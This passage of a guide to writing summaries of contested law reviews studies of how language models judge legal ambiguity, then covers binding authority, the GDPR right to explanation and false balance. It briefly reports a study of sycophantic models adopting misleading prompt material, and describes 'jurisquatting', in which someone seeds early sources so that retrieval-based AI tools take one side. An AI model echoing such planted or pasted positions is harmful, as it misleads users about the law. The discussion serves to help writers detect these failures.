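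The 2026 version of Purushothama and colleagues' study comes closer to answering this. It uses 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. More than 1,300 American English speakers had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 judgments per scenario. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 15 models, from the small, old GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters. They worded the question in nine ways without changing its content. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or added the word "not".

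Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave the same answer to all 138. Models' judgments also varied with the wording, and only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

GPT-4, the strongest model, was more consistent than that figure suggests. It was unanimous on only five scenarios, but on 125 of the 138 it gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings. Four wordings accounted for 67% of the minority answers. Three of them used "disagree" or "not", and one used both in a way that people also find hard to follow. Those answers reflect the models' trouble with negation more than the content of the insurance policies. Even without the four wordings, the answers were unanimous for only a third of the combinations, so confusing questions don't explain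 all of the inconsistency.

Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the probability a model assigned to "not covered" from the probability it assigned to "covered", then checked how well the difference predicted the share of people who said "covered". GPT-4 did best when given the plain yes-or-no question, with the difference explaining 60% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.60). Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model reached 0.52, and every smaller model did worse.

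GPT-4's certainty is misleading. The line that best fits its results predicts that when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", about 82% of people agreed, and that when it put all its probability on "not covered", about 30% still thought the loss was covered. A summary writer who took a certain "not covered" as proof that the text was clear would overlook nearly a third of readers.

The gap was sometimes much wider in individual scenarios. In one, an insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". A sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 leaned heavily toward "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

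The probabilities also mean different things in different models. GPT-4's ranged from 0 to 1, while those from Ministral, a smaller model, stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6. A value of 0.5 is ordinary for Ministral but indicates unusual uncertainty for GPT-4, so no single cutoff for "disputed" would suit both.

### Cases that divided judges

Insurance scenarios test whether a model can predict how ordinary readers interpret a text. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) examines disputes among lawyers, using 500 federal appeals in which the judges split two to one. The researchers instructed OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names and presenting both sides with equal strength. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which party should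 win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words at temperature 0.

Gemini still changed sides at least once on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude on 10.6%. The companies don't publish enough about their systems to establish why, but the researchers suggest that tiny rounding differences between servers may be the cause. The models also reasoned step by step before answering, so a small early difference could grow into a different answer.

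Blair-Stanek and Van Durme present this instability as a defect, and in a judge it would be. For someone using a model to find disputes, the stable answers are more worrying. All 500 cases had divided real judges, so a perfect detector would have given varying answers on every one, but Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them. It did so even though each question included the best arguments for both sides, which a writer with only the statute wouldn't have. The set included no cases that judges had found easy, so the study can't show whether the models' answers vary less on those.

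The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Instability therefore depended mostly on the model and only a little on the case. The answers also predicted the outcome poorly. Across all 10,000 answers from each model, agreement with the court ranged from 46% to 54%, although the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time.

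The content of the conflicting answers was more useful. A legal expert read pairs in which one model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. In a case about commercial speech, the answers depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, a standard that courts apply case by case. A writer who compared the two answers would have found the point in dispute.

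Scher tested ambiguity more directly, using eight Ninth Circuit decisions from 2023 to 2025 in which the court had ruled explicitly on whether a text was ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 paraphrases of the question in each case, and GPT-4 Turbo answered each with a number from 0 to 100. For each paraphrase, Scher averaged the five most probable numbers, weighted by their probabilities. This method combines stated confidence with token probabilities and avoids the distortion from temperature. He treated an average near the middle of the scale as a finding of ambiguity.

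| Case | Disputed words | Court's finding | GPT-4 Turbo's average | Same finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | 66 | Yes |
| *Gonzales* | "function or duty" | Clear, though separate opinions found ambiguity | Almost 100 | Yes |
| *Leuthauser* | "investigative or law enforcement officers" | Clear | 32 | No |
| *M&T Farms* | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | 98 | No |
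| *Toledo* | "charged with" | Clear | 43 | No |
| *Paulson* | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Clear, with a dissent finding ambiguity | Overwhelmingly "yes" | Yes |
| *Scheu* | "abduct" | Clear | 99 | Yes |
| *Trumbull* | "large capacity magazine" | Ambiguous, though a concurrence found it clear | 100 | No |

The model matched the court in four cases out of eight. (Scher's text gives five at one point, but his table shows four.) Even that count overstates how well it did. In *Buero*, the answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100. Some paraphrases produced a confident "no" and others a confident "yes", so the average of 66 suggested doubt that many of the answers did not express. *Leuthauser* and *Toledo* showed similar clusters.

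Ten answers of 50 have the same average as five answers of 0 and five of 100. The two-part score that Dong and colleagues use for human raters can separate these cases if the writer treats each paraphrase of the question as a rater. Answers split between 0 and 100 would make the between-rater part high, which, with a single model, is a warning that the wording of the question may be driving the result. Scher says people would have produced a bell curve, but he had no survey of these questions, and people who firmly hold opposite readings could also cluster at both ends.

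*Paulson* exposes another flaw in Scher's measure. The measure records agreement between the court and GPT-4 Turbo because both count as finding the text clear, but they gave it opposite readings. The court applied the date to only one of two verbs, while the model applied it to both. For a summary writer, two confident and incompatible readings are a strong sign of a dispute.

The wording of the question also matters in *Trumbull*. Scher asked whether a Glock loaded with 17 rounds was capable of accepting a large capacity magazine, and the model answered 100 every time. The majority had found the phrase ambiguous because "large" is a matter of degree. A confident answer about one gun doesn't reveal where "large" begins, so a question about a borderline magazine would have been a better test.

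A court's finding of ambiguity is an imperfect benchmark, because judges have reasons to prefer one label or the other. A broader test treats a text as in doubt if the court found it ambiguous or its judges disagreed about whether it was. Five of the eight texts meet that test: *Buero*, *Gonzales*, *M&T Farms*, *Paulson* and *Trumbull*. GPT-4 Turbo's averages flagged only *Buero* among these, and they also flagged two of the three texts for which Scher's table records no doubt. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a writer who relied on these averages would have missed four of the five disputes and investigated two passages unnecessarily.

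### Models vary less than people

Many legal standards are deliberately vague, and for these the spread of opinion matters as much as the typical answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel studied such standards by asking people and 26 language models what would be reasonable in 25 situations, including how much notice a landlord should give before entering a rented home. The models' typical answers were generally close to the human ones. The models leaned measurably to one side on 19 of the questions, but the lean was extreme on only four. The largest lean was on immigrant detention, where a model's answer exceeded a person's in about 94% of random pairings.

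Even when the models' typical answers fell within the human range, they varied less than people's answers did. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A writer who asked a few chatbots about "reasonable notice" might get nearly the same number of hours from each and report that number as the law. The models also gave government agencies and corporations more leeway than people did, so the opinions missing from their answers may come mostly from one side.

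Kruse (2026) found more favorable evidence after giving GPT-4o the demographic profiles of the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle" and having it answer as each of them. The simulated and human distributions of answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that a model can reproduce a spread of opinion when asked to play many different people. But the result concerns one much-discussed word, and the survey was public long before the experiment, so GPT-4o may have seen its results in training, a risk Kruse discusses. The simulated raters of campus speech policies, who applied newly written texts, matched people less well.

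Martínez is also more optimistic than Scher or Choi. He found that leading models predicted linguistic consensus about as well as judges did in real cases, though no better. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of his items. It therefore identified the most common reading reasonably well, but that doesn't help much with finding the others, because a model can pick the majority correctly whether the split is 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

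The laypeople in these studies are the wrong comparison for many legal summaries, because judges can disagree about a text that ordinary readers find easy, as the dispute over trading a gun for cocaine showed. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared eight models with laypeople and legal professionals on questions about consumer contracts and found that most of the models were closer to the laypeople. A model may therefore be confident about a passage for the same reason a layperson would be, and its answers may give no sign that lawyers have argued about the passage for years.

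### Results from newer models

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Petersen and others (2026) followed up by collecting new human judgments on similar insurance scenarios and testing GPT-5 with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording, which suggests that newer models are steadier, but its answers still correlated poorly with people's.

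A more consistent model gives fewer false signs of a dispute when wording is awkward, but it also produces fewer contradictions that might have made a writer look again. Its answers still differ from human opinion.

A model's stated uncertainty looks more promising as a sign of dispute in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), which compares models' answers with those of three human annotators. Each question had two opposing answers and an "uncertain" option. Every model chose "uncertain" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. The models also tended to be too cautious. For most of them, the most common mismatch was choosing "uncertain" when an annotator had picked a side. The questions came from legal philosophy, and nobody has yet shown the same pattern for disputed statutes.

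Newer models can be swayed by misleading material in a prompt, a weakness that paraphrasing won't reveal. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) inserted such material into legal questions and measured how well models' answers stayed consistent with their prior knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, scored 43.1%, against 78.2% for the older and smaller Llama 3.1. The researchers suspect that training in long chains of reasoning makes a model more likely to rationalize the material it is given. If a writer pastes in one party's brief and then asks whether the statute is clear, a confident answer may only repeat the brief's position.

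### Which signals to use, and how

Asking a model the same question in different wordings is the most practical way to look for signs of a dispute, because it requires only access to the model. The rewordings should keep the content the same, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or reversing the order of the options, and should avoid negation. Questions about a borderline case work better than questions about the passage in general. The writer should keep every answer, because an average hides opposite ones, and should read the reasons given on each side. If the reasons rest on different meanings of the same words, the writer has two candidate readings to look for in the record. If one side depends on a plain misreading, there may be no dispute.

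Token probabilities can help show how contested a passage is if they are available and the writer compares passages within one model, not across models. They are less informative when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled on "yes" or "no" by the time the model gives its answer. The probability will then be close to 0 or 1 however contested the passage is. Running the whole process several times, including the reasoning, is more informative.

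A confidence number alone is the weakest signal of a dispute. It is worth adding examples and an explicit "uncertain" option to the question. Purushothama and colleagues mention an earlier study by Waldon and others in which InstructGPT, a 2022 model, predicted more consensus among readers than there was. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the error.

Waldon and colleagues recommend using several models and prompts, recording the settings, checking specific claims independently and bringing in experts. Using several models guards against the quirks of one, but not against errors they share. On two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that unanimous panels of models were right only 77% and 70% of the time. It traced shared errors on the science questions to conventions or rules of thumb that every model applied.

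Before relying on any of these signals, a writer can test them on passages already known to be disputed or settled, such as a few live circuit splits and a few points that courts settled long ago. The writer should count both the disputes the model missed and the settled points it flagged as disputed.

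## Gathering the readings and weighing their authority

Once a writer knows that a passage is contested, the next step is to list its readings and who supports each one. The list should contain more than the summary will use. Without it, the writer can't tell whether a reading comes from a court whose decisions bind the reader or from a single blog post.

### What to record for each reading

Each entry needs to state the reading in one sentence and give the words it relies on, the argument for it, who holds it (courts, agencies or scholars), the jurisdiction, and the date the writer last checked it. The date matters because a court can settle a point at any time, as the tariff dispute showed.

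Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, offers a useful test of what counts as a reading. Ringe looks for sentences in which the German Federal Constitutional Court interprets a statute. A sentence qualifies only if it makes a claim about the content of a specific provision, applies beyond the facts of the case, and is open to disagreement. "The rule forbids vehicles in the park" fails because it repeats the text, while "the rule forbids anything with an engine" passes. Ringe also excludes claims that a court bases on its earlier decisions. A summary writer should instead trace those claims to the earlier decision, which often contains the argument.

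Ringe classifies arguments using four categories from the German jurist Karl Larenz. A grammatical argument relies on the meaning of the words, a systematic one on how the provision fits with others, and a historical one on what the legislature intended. An objective-teleological argument relies on the structure of the subject area and on underlying legal principles, regardless of what the legislature intended. Recording the category shows whether two readings conflict over the words or over the method. The category can depend on which provision is in dispute. In one German case, a sentence about the word "redetermination" in Section 46 of the electoral act is a systematic argument, although it looks grammatical, because the court was using it to interpret Section 37.

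Language models can help fill in this field, but they make many mistakes. Ringe tested four models on seven yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a historical argument. Their mean F1 scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Systematic arguments were usually the hardest to identify. Ringe notes that models often overlook arguments when asked to extract all of them from a passage, so asking about one sentence at a time is better.

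### Which decisions on a statute bind the reader

A court must follow a binding decision and may follow a persuasive one. A US federal appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts in its own circuit but are only persuasive elsewhere. In the detention dispute, the majority of appeals courts rejected the government's reading, but this was little help to a detainee in a circuit that had accepted it, because trial judges there had to apply that reading until the Supreme Court ruled. The list should therefore record which courts hold each reading as well as how many.

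A US state's highest court has the final say on what the state's statutes mean, and even the US Supreme Court accepts its interpretation. In Germany, by contrast, most decisions of the higher courts don't formally bind lower courts in later cases, although judges usually follow them. The main exception is the Federal Constitutional Court, whose decisions are binding.

Only the reasoning a court needed to reach its result is binding. Judge Newsom's remarks about language models, for example, aren't binding because they appear in separate opinions. Dissents aren't binding either, but they still belong in the list of readings.

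### Preambles and recitals

The recitals in the preamble to an EU law can guide how courts interpret its articles. But in *Nilsson* (1998), the EU Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force, and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A recital can therefore help a court choose between meanings that an article allows, but it can't justify one that the article rules out.

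EU legislators sometimes use this difference in weight to reach a compromise. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary by the policy blog Truth on the Market on a proposed reform of EU data law, observes that what remained of several disputed changes had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A summary that presents a recital's content as a rule would misrepresent that compromise. It should keep "companies must" for articles and use wording such as "the preamble suggests that companies should" for recitals.

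American judges disagree about how much weight to give a law's opening clause. The Second Amendment begins "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State," and then protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this right belongs to individuals and does not depend on service in a militia. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, interpreted the main clause first and then checked that the result was consistent with the opening clause. He thought an opening clause can resolve an ambiguity in the main clause but does not limit or expand its scope.

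Justice Stevens objected in dissent that courts don't ordinarily leave a preamble until the end. He thought the opening clause stated the Amendment's purpose and showed that the right concerned service in a militia. The two sides disagreed about the weight of the preamble as well as the meaning of "keep and bear Arms". For a dispute like this, the list should record how much weight each side gives the preamble, because that explains much of why their conclusions differ.

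### Regulations and agency explanations

The agency that wrote a regulation often explains what it means, and American courts sometimes defer to that explanation. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) sets the limits. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in the 1980s, and his case depended on what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records in one of its own rules. The Supreme Court kept deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, but only under these conditions:

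- The regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation.
- The agency's reading is reasonable, meaning that it falls within the range of meanings the text leaves open.
- The reading is the agency's official position and not, for example, the view of one employee.
- The reading draws on the agency's expertise.
- The reading reflects fair and considered judgment, so a position invented for a lawsuit or one that takes people by surprise does not qualify.

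The Court sent the case back, and Kisor lost again in 2020. The appeals court decided that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning in the rule and that the agency had read it correctly, so the court ruled for the agency without deferring to it.

*Kisor* applies only to regulations. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference for statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). The list should therefore record whether an agency is interpreting its own rule or an act of Congress, and where the interpretation appears.

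The most useful source is usually the preamble, the explanation that US agencies publish with a new regulation. It is official and dates from the same time as the rule, but it may not persuade a court. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed a drug-labeling rule in 2000, it said the rule would not override state law. In the preamble to the final rule in 2006, the agency said the opposite. The Supreme Court gave that statement no weight in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), partly because the agency had given the public no chance to comment on it.

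### A worked example: does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Lawyers argued for years about whether it entitles people to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan. The dispute concerns these passages:

- Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and Article 22(2) makes exceptions.
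- Article 22(3) requires safeguards under two of the exceptions. They include "at least" the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. An explanation is not on the list.
- Recital 71 has a similar list that does include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision".
- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who ask for it to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

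In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would effectively create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a paper first posted late that year that no such right existed. They pointed out that only the recital mentions an explanation and that recitals don't bind. The drafting history supported them, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the explanation in the article itself and the final text left it out. They accepted that Article 15(1)(h) gives people some information, but it refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which they took to mean a general description of how a system works and not the reasons for one person's result.

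Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in 2017, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if the person receiving it can use it, for instance to contest a decision, and that Articles 13 to 15 therefore do provide a right to explanation. They also doubted that describing a system is separate from explaining one of its results, since someone who knows how the system works and what data went in can often work out why it produced that result. In the same year, Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave suggested another basis for a right to explanation, since a right to contest a decision may imply a right to know the reasons for it.

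As of 2017, no court had ruled on the question, and scholars on both sides had serious arguments. A summary written then should have presented the question as contested.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her finances too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

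The Court looked at the wording, then the context, then the purpose. It found that some language versions emphasize how useful the information is and others how important it is, and treated these meanings as complementary. It reasoned that people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It then turned to Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

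The Court thus used the recital to interpret an article and based the right on that article, which is consistent with *Nilsson*. It was a different article from the one many people had been arguing about. A summary that attributes the right to Article 22 or Recital 71 is correct that the right exists but cites the wrong source.

The ruling also requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National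 law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case.

The Court interpreted Article 15(1)(h) and did not decide whether Article 22(3) contains its own right to an explanation. The answer could matter in practice because people have to request information under Article 15, whereas a company must build in the safeguards under Article 22(3) without waiting for a request. National courts must still decide how much detail is enough in each case and when a trade secret outweighs a person's interest in knowing.

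The boundary of "solely automated" is uncertain too. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, notes that *SCHUFA* did not settle the scope of Article 15(1)(h). *Dun & Bradstreet* later settled that question, but lawyers can still argue about how heavily a human decision-maker must rely on a score for it to count as the decision.

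The writer's list might now look like this. All three readings concern EU law, and the last column gives their status in December 2026.

| Reading | Words relied on | Argument | Who holds or held it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can obtain an explanation of their own result on request | "meaningful information about the logic involved", Article 15(1)(h) | They need it to contest the decision | Selbst and Powles (2017); Court of Justice of the EU (2025) | Binding |
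| People can obtain only a general description of the system | "envisaged consequences", Article 15(1)(h) | The phrase looks forward, and only a recital mentions an explanation | Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2016) | Rejected in 2025; history only |
| Article 22 itself requires an explanation | "to contest the decision", Article 22(3), with Recital 71 | A right to contest implies a right to reasons | Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), as a possibility | Undecided |

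The United Kingdom needs separate entries. It kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but British courts aren't bound by decisions the Court of Justice made after 2020, though they may take them into account. In 2025, the British Parliament passed an act that replaces Article 22 with new provisions.

### Checking for later amendments

The EU may soon change Article 22 as well, through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains that the package would let companies automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission's version also changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them.

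The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has moved away from some of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions, and one of its recitals adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The draft would move the safeguards from Article 22(3) to Article 22(2), and they still don't mention an explanation.

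The same draft leaves Article 15(1)(h) unchanged but would affect how people use it. A new version of Article 12(5) would let companies charge for a request, or refuse it, if they can show that the person had an abusive intention. The right to an explanation depends on such requests, so a writer who checked only Article 22 would miss this change.

None of these changes is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on October 21. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected that position in February. A summary from December 2026 should therefore describe the existing articles as the law and mention the proposal separately, with its date.

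### How legal reference works mark disagreement

Writers can borrow lawyers' long-standing conventions for recording disagreement. American treatises often give a "majority rule" and a "minority rule", which usually reflect how many states follow each. Because these labels describe the country as a whole, they can mislead a reader about the law in a particular state. Most states, for example, let injured people recover some damages if they were partly at fault for an accident. But the minority rule is the law in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which generally let them recover nothing.

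The American Law Institute's Restatements, which are influential summaries of judge-made law, state one rule in bold type and discuss the others in notes. The institute doesn't always choose the majority rule, so a writer shouldn't assume that most states follow the rule in bold type.

German legal commentaries, which explain a statute section by section, use a finer set of labels. They usually abbreviate the *herrschende Meinung*, or prevailing opinion, as "h.M." and use "a.A." (*andere Ansicht*, another view) to introduce opposing views, normally with citations. Commentators can also distinguish the courts' settled case law from the prevailing view among scholars. This helps when the two differ, since someone planning a lawsuit mostly needs to know how the courts interpret the law.

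The label "h.M." (herrschende Meinung, or "prevailing opinion") doesn't show how support for an opinion was counted. A prevailing opinion may rest on decades of decisions or on a few commentators who cite one another. A writer who finds the label should follow the citations and record which courts and commentators support the opinion. A model that translates "h.M." as "the law is" removes the disagreement the label signals.

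Citators, databases that track how later courts have treated a decision, help with the date field. They show whether a higher court has reversed a case and which courts have declined to follow it. But a warning flag may concern a different point in the same decision, so the writer still has to read the later case.

### Which readings to leave out

A summary can't report every reading that someone has proposed. No study has established where the line should be, but the definition of a contested passage suggests a threshold. A reading goes in if it has at least one of these kinds of support:

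- A court has adopted it, or a judge has defended it in a reasoned separate opinion.
- The agency responsible for the text holds it as its official position.
- At least two legal scholars, working independently and not acting for a party, have defended it in print.

A reading that a binding decision has rejected moves from the live readings to the history.

A threshold is meant to prevent *false balance*, the presentation of two views as comparable when nearly all the experts hold one of them. The best-known evidence comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's study of 636 articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it, even though climate scientists broadly agreed that humans contributed.

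Some Americans insist that wages are not "income" under the tax code, and many websites repeat the claim. Courts reject it as frivolous, and the Internal Revenue Service publishes a long rebuttal of this and similar arguments. A model that counted web pages might include the claim in a summary, but the threshold excludes it because no court, agency or body of scholarship supports it.

The opposite risk is excluding a minority reading that later wins. Before 2001, every federal appeals court that had considered the individual-right reading of the Second Amendment, which later won in *Heller*, had rejected it. Retired Chief Justice Warren Burger called it a fraud on the American public in 1991. A writer who relied on the courts or on Burger's reputation would have left it out. But it would have met the threshold, because the historian Robert Shalhope and the law professor Sanford Levinson had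 both published serious support for it by 1989.

Employment law gives a similar result. Scholars argued for years that the ban on discrimination "because of sex" in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers sexual orientation, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accepted that reading in 2015. No federal appeals court adopted it until 2017. The Supreme Court did so in 2020, by six votes to three, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*.

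The threshold can also admit a reading too late. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". In 2012 the law professor Jonathan Adler and the policy analyst Michael Cannon argued that this ruled out credits on exchanges run by the federal government. Because they made the argument in a joint paper and were both promoting it in public, it would probably have failed the test of two independent scholars. On the same day in July 2014, two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on the question. The reading lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, but three justices accepted it. Writers should therefore keep excluded readings in their working list and check them again whenever they update the summary.

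Meeting the threshold doesn't entitle a reading to equal space. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler found that people became worse at telling strong agreement among economists from weak agreement when they read a comment from each side, even though they also saw how many economists held each view. The study wasn't about law, but it suggests that stating how many supporters each reading has may not correct the impression of an even split created by two paragraphs of equal length.

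### Thin and planted sources

Many AI tools answer by retrieval, which means they search for documents and have a model write from what they find. A list of readings built this way can only include those in documents the tool could open. On a new question, there may be very few such documents.

Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, describes an example from France. The government may take the unprecedented step of adopting a budget by ordinance, without a vote in parliament. Lawyers are unsure whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council would have the power to review it. Most of the debate is in paywalled academic journals, but Denys de Béchillon, a prominent constitutional scholar, published an open blog post that favors the Council of State.

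When Charlotin put the question to AI models, they relied mainly on that post and tended to answer that the Council of State was competent. Some models noted that the debate was still open, especially when he asked in French, but they leaned on the same source. In most of his attempts the models also cited a rival blog post that favors the Constitutional Council, but they rarely used it for more than background. The citations would therefore have looked balanced to anyone who didn't open them. Charlotin doesn't give the number of attempts, so his example shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

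Someone could deliberately influence the models by publishing the first accessible article on a question and waiting for other people's AI tools to find it, though nothing in this example suggests that de Béchillon meant to do so. Charlotin calls this *jurisquatting* and admits that it is hard to distinguish from a helpful contribution. He suggests considering the author's interest (a scholar or a lawyer in a pending case), the timing (before or after others had written on the question) and the author's status. High status can make the problem worse, because models tend to give official sources more weight, and a government can shift the answer toward its own position by publishing explanatory notes.

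A writer should check where each reading comes from, since ten articles that repeat one blog post count as one source. The writer should also search in the language of the jurisdiction, look separately for arguments against the leading answer, and open each cited source to see which side it takes. If the main journals are behind a paywall, a law library may have them. If the writer still can't read them, the source list should mark them as unread, and the summary shouldn't describe the reading the writer found as the prevailing one.

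## Choosing whether to state one reading, flag several or rank them

After listing the readings of a contested passage, the writer decides how many to show and whether to rank them. This choice rests mostly on argument, because the experiments described so far tested how people and models read legal texts and did not compare forms of summary. One of the arguments, about whether a disputed text has a single correct meaning, is much older than language models.

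### The case for stating one reading

Many people read a summary of a law because they have to decide what to do. An employer wants to know whether to pay overtime, and a tenant wants to know whether she can withhold her rent. If a summary gives them two incompatible readings and stops there, they have to choose between them, and they usually know less about the law than whoever wrote the summary.

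Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford, gave a deeper reason to look for one answer. He argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right one. One of his favorite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in New York's highest court. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance, and the state's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. A dissenting judge would have applied the statute as written. On Hart's view, existing law doesn't settle some cases like this, so judges have to make new law. Dworkin thought the judges were disagreeing about what the law already was, and that one side was mistaken.

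To explain how a judge could find the right answer, Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. Hercules identifies the readings that fit existing statutes and decisions well enough, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. If Dworkin is right, a summary that only lists two readings reports lawyers' opinions without stating what the law is.

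In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of statutes. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has "a single, best meaning" and that courts may not accept any other. A summary that only describes both readings as reasonable therefore omits the next step an American court would take, which is to decide which reading is best.

### Why a right answer may be out of the writer's reach

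Dworkin argued that a right answer exists, but accepted that no procedure can prove which answer it is and that competent lawyers will keep disagreeing. The last step in the reasoning of Hercules, his ideal judge, also requires moral judgment. Legal systems authorize judges, but not writers of summaries, to exercise that judgment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two assumptions behind Judge Newsom's question about trampolines and landscaping: that it has a correct answer, and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the first deserves just as much doubt. Without addressing whether legal meaning is ever fully determinate, they note that even most committed textualists accept that legal materials sometimes don't settle a hard case.

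Justice Kagan similarly objected in her *Loper Bright* dissent that some statutory questions have no single right answer for a court to find, such as when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein". The majority partly allowed for this. It recognized that Congress sometimes uses words like "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give an agency discretion, and that in such cases the best reading is that the agency may choose within limits. A summary of such a provision can state one reading, that the agency has a choice, but it shouldn't present the agency's current policy as what the statute requires.

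*Loper Bright* also doesn't establish in advance which reading is best. The appeals courts that divided over immigration detention were all looking for the best reading of the same statute.

A reading that a court rejects can still have legal consequences. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to notify customers if a credit report leads to an "increase" in what they pay. The insurer Safeco thought this didn't cover the first price it offered a new customer. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected that reading but held that Safeco had not acted recklessly, because its reading was not unreasonable. Safeco therefore did not owe the damages that the Act imposes for willful violations. A summary that gave only the Court's reading would have described the duty correctly but omitted the reason Safeco didn't have to pay.

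### Official guidance that sounds too clear

Governments were summarizing contested law for the public long before they had chatbots. The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to do so clearly. In a 2017 article, the tax scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains tax law in its publications. They use the word *simplexity* for official explanations that make complicated law sound simple. The IRS does this when it presents contested law as a clear rule, adds its own gloss or leaves out exceptions.

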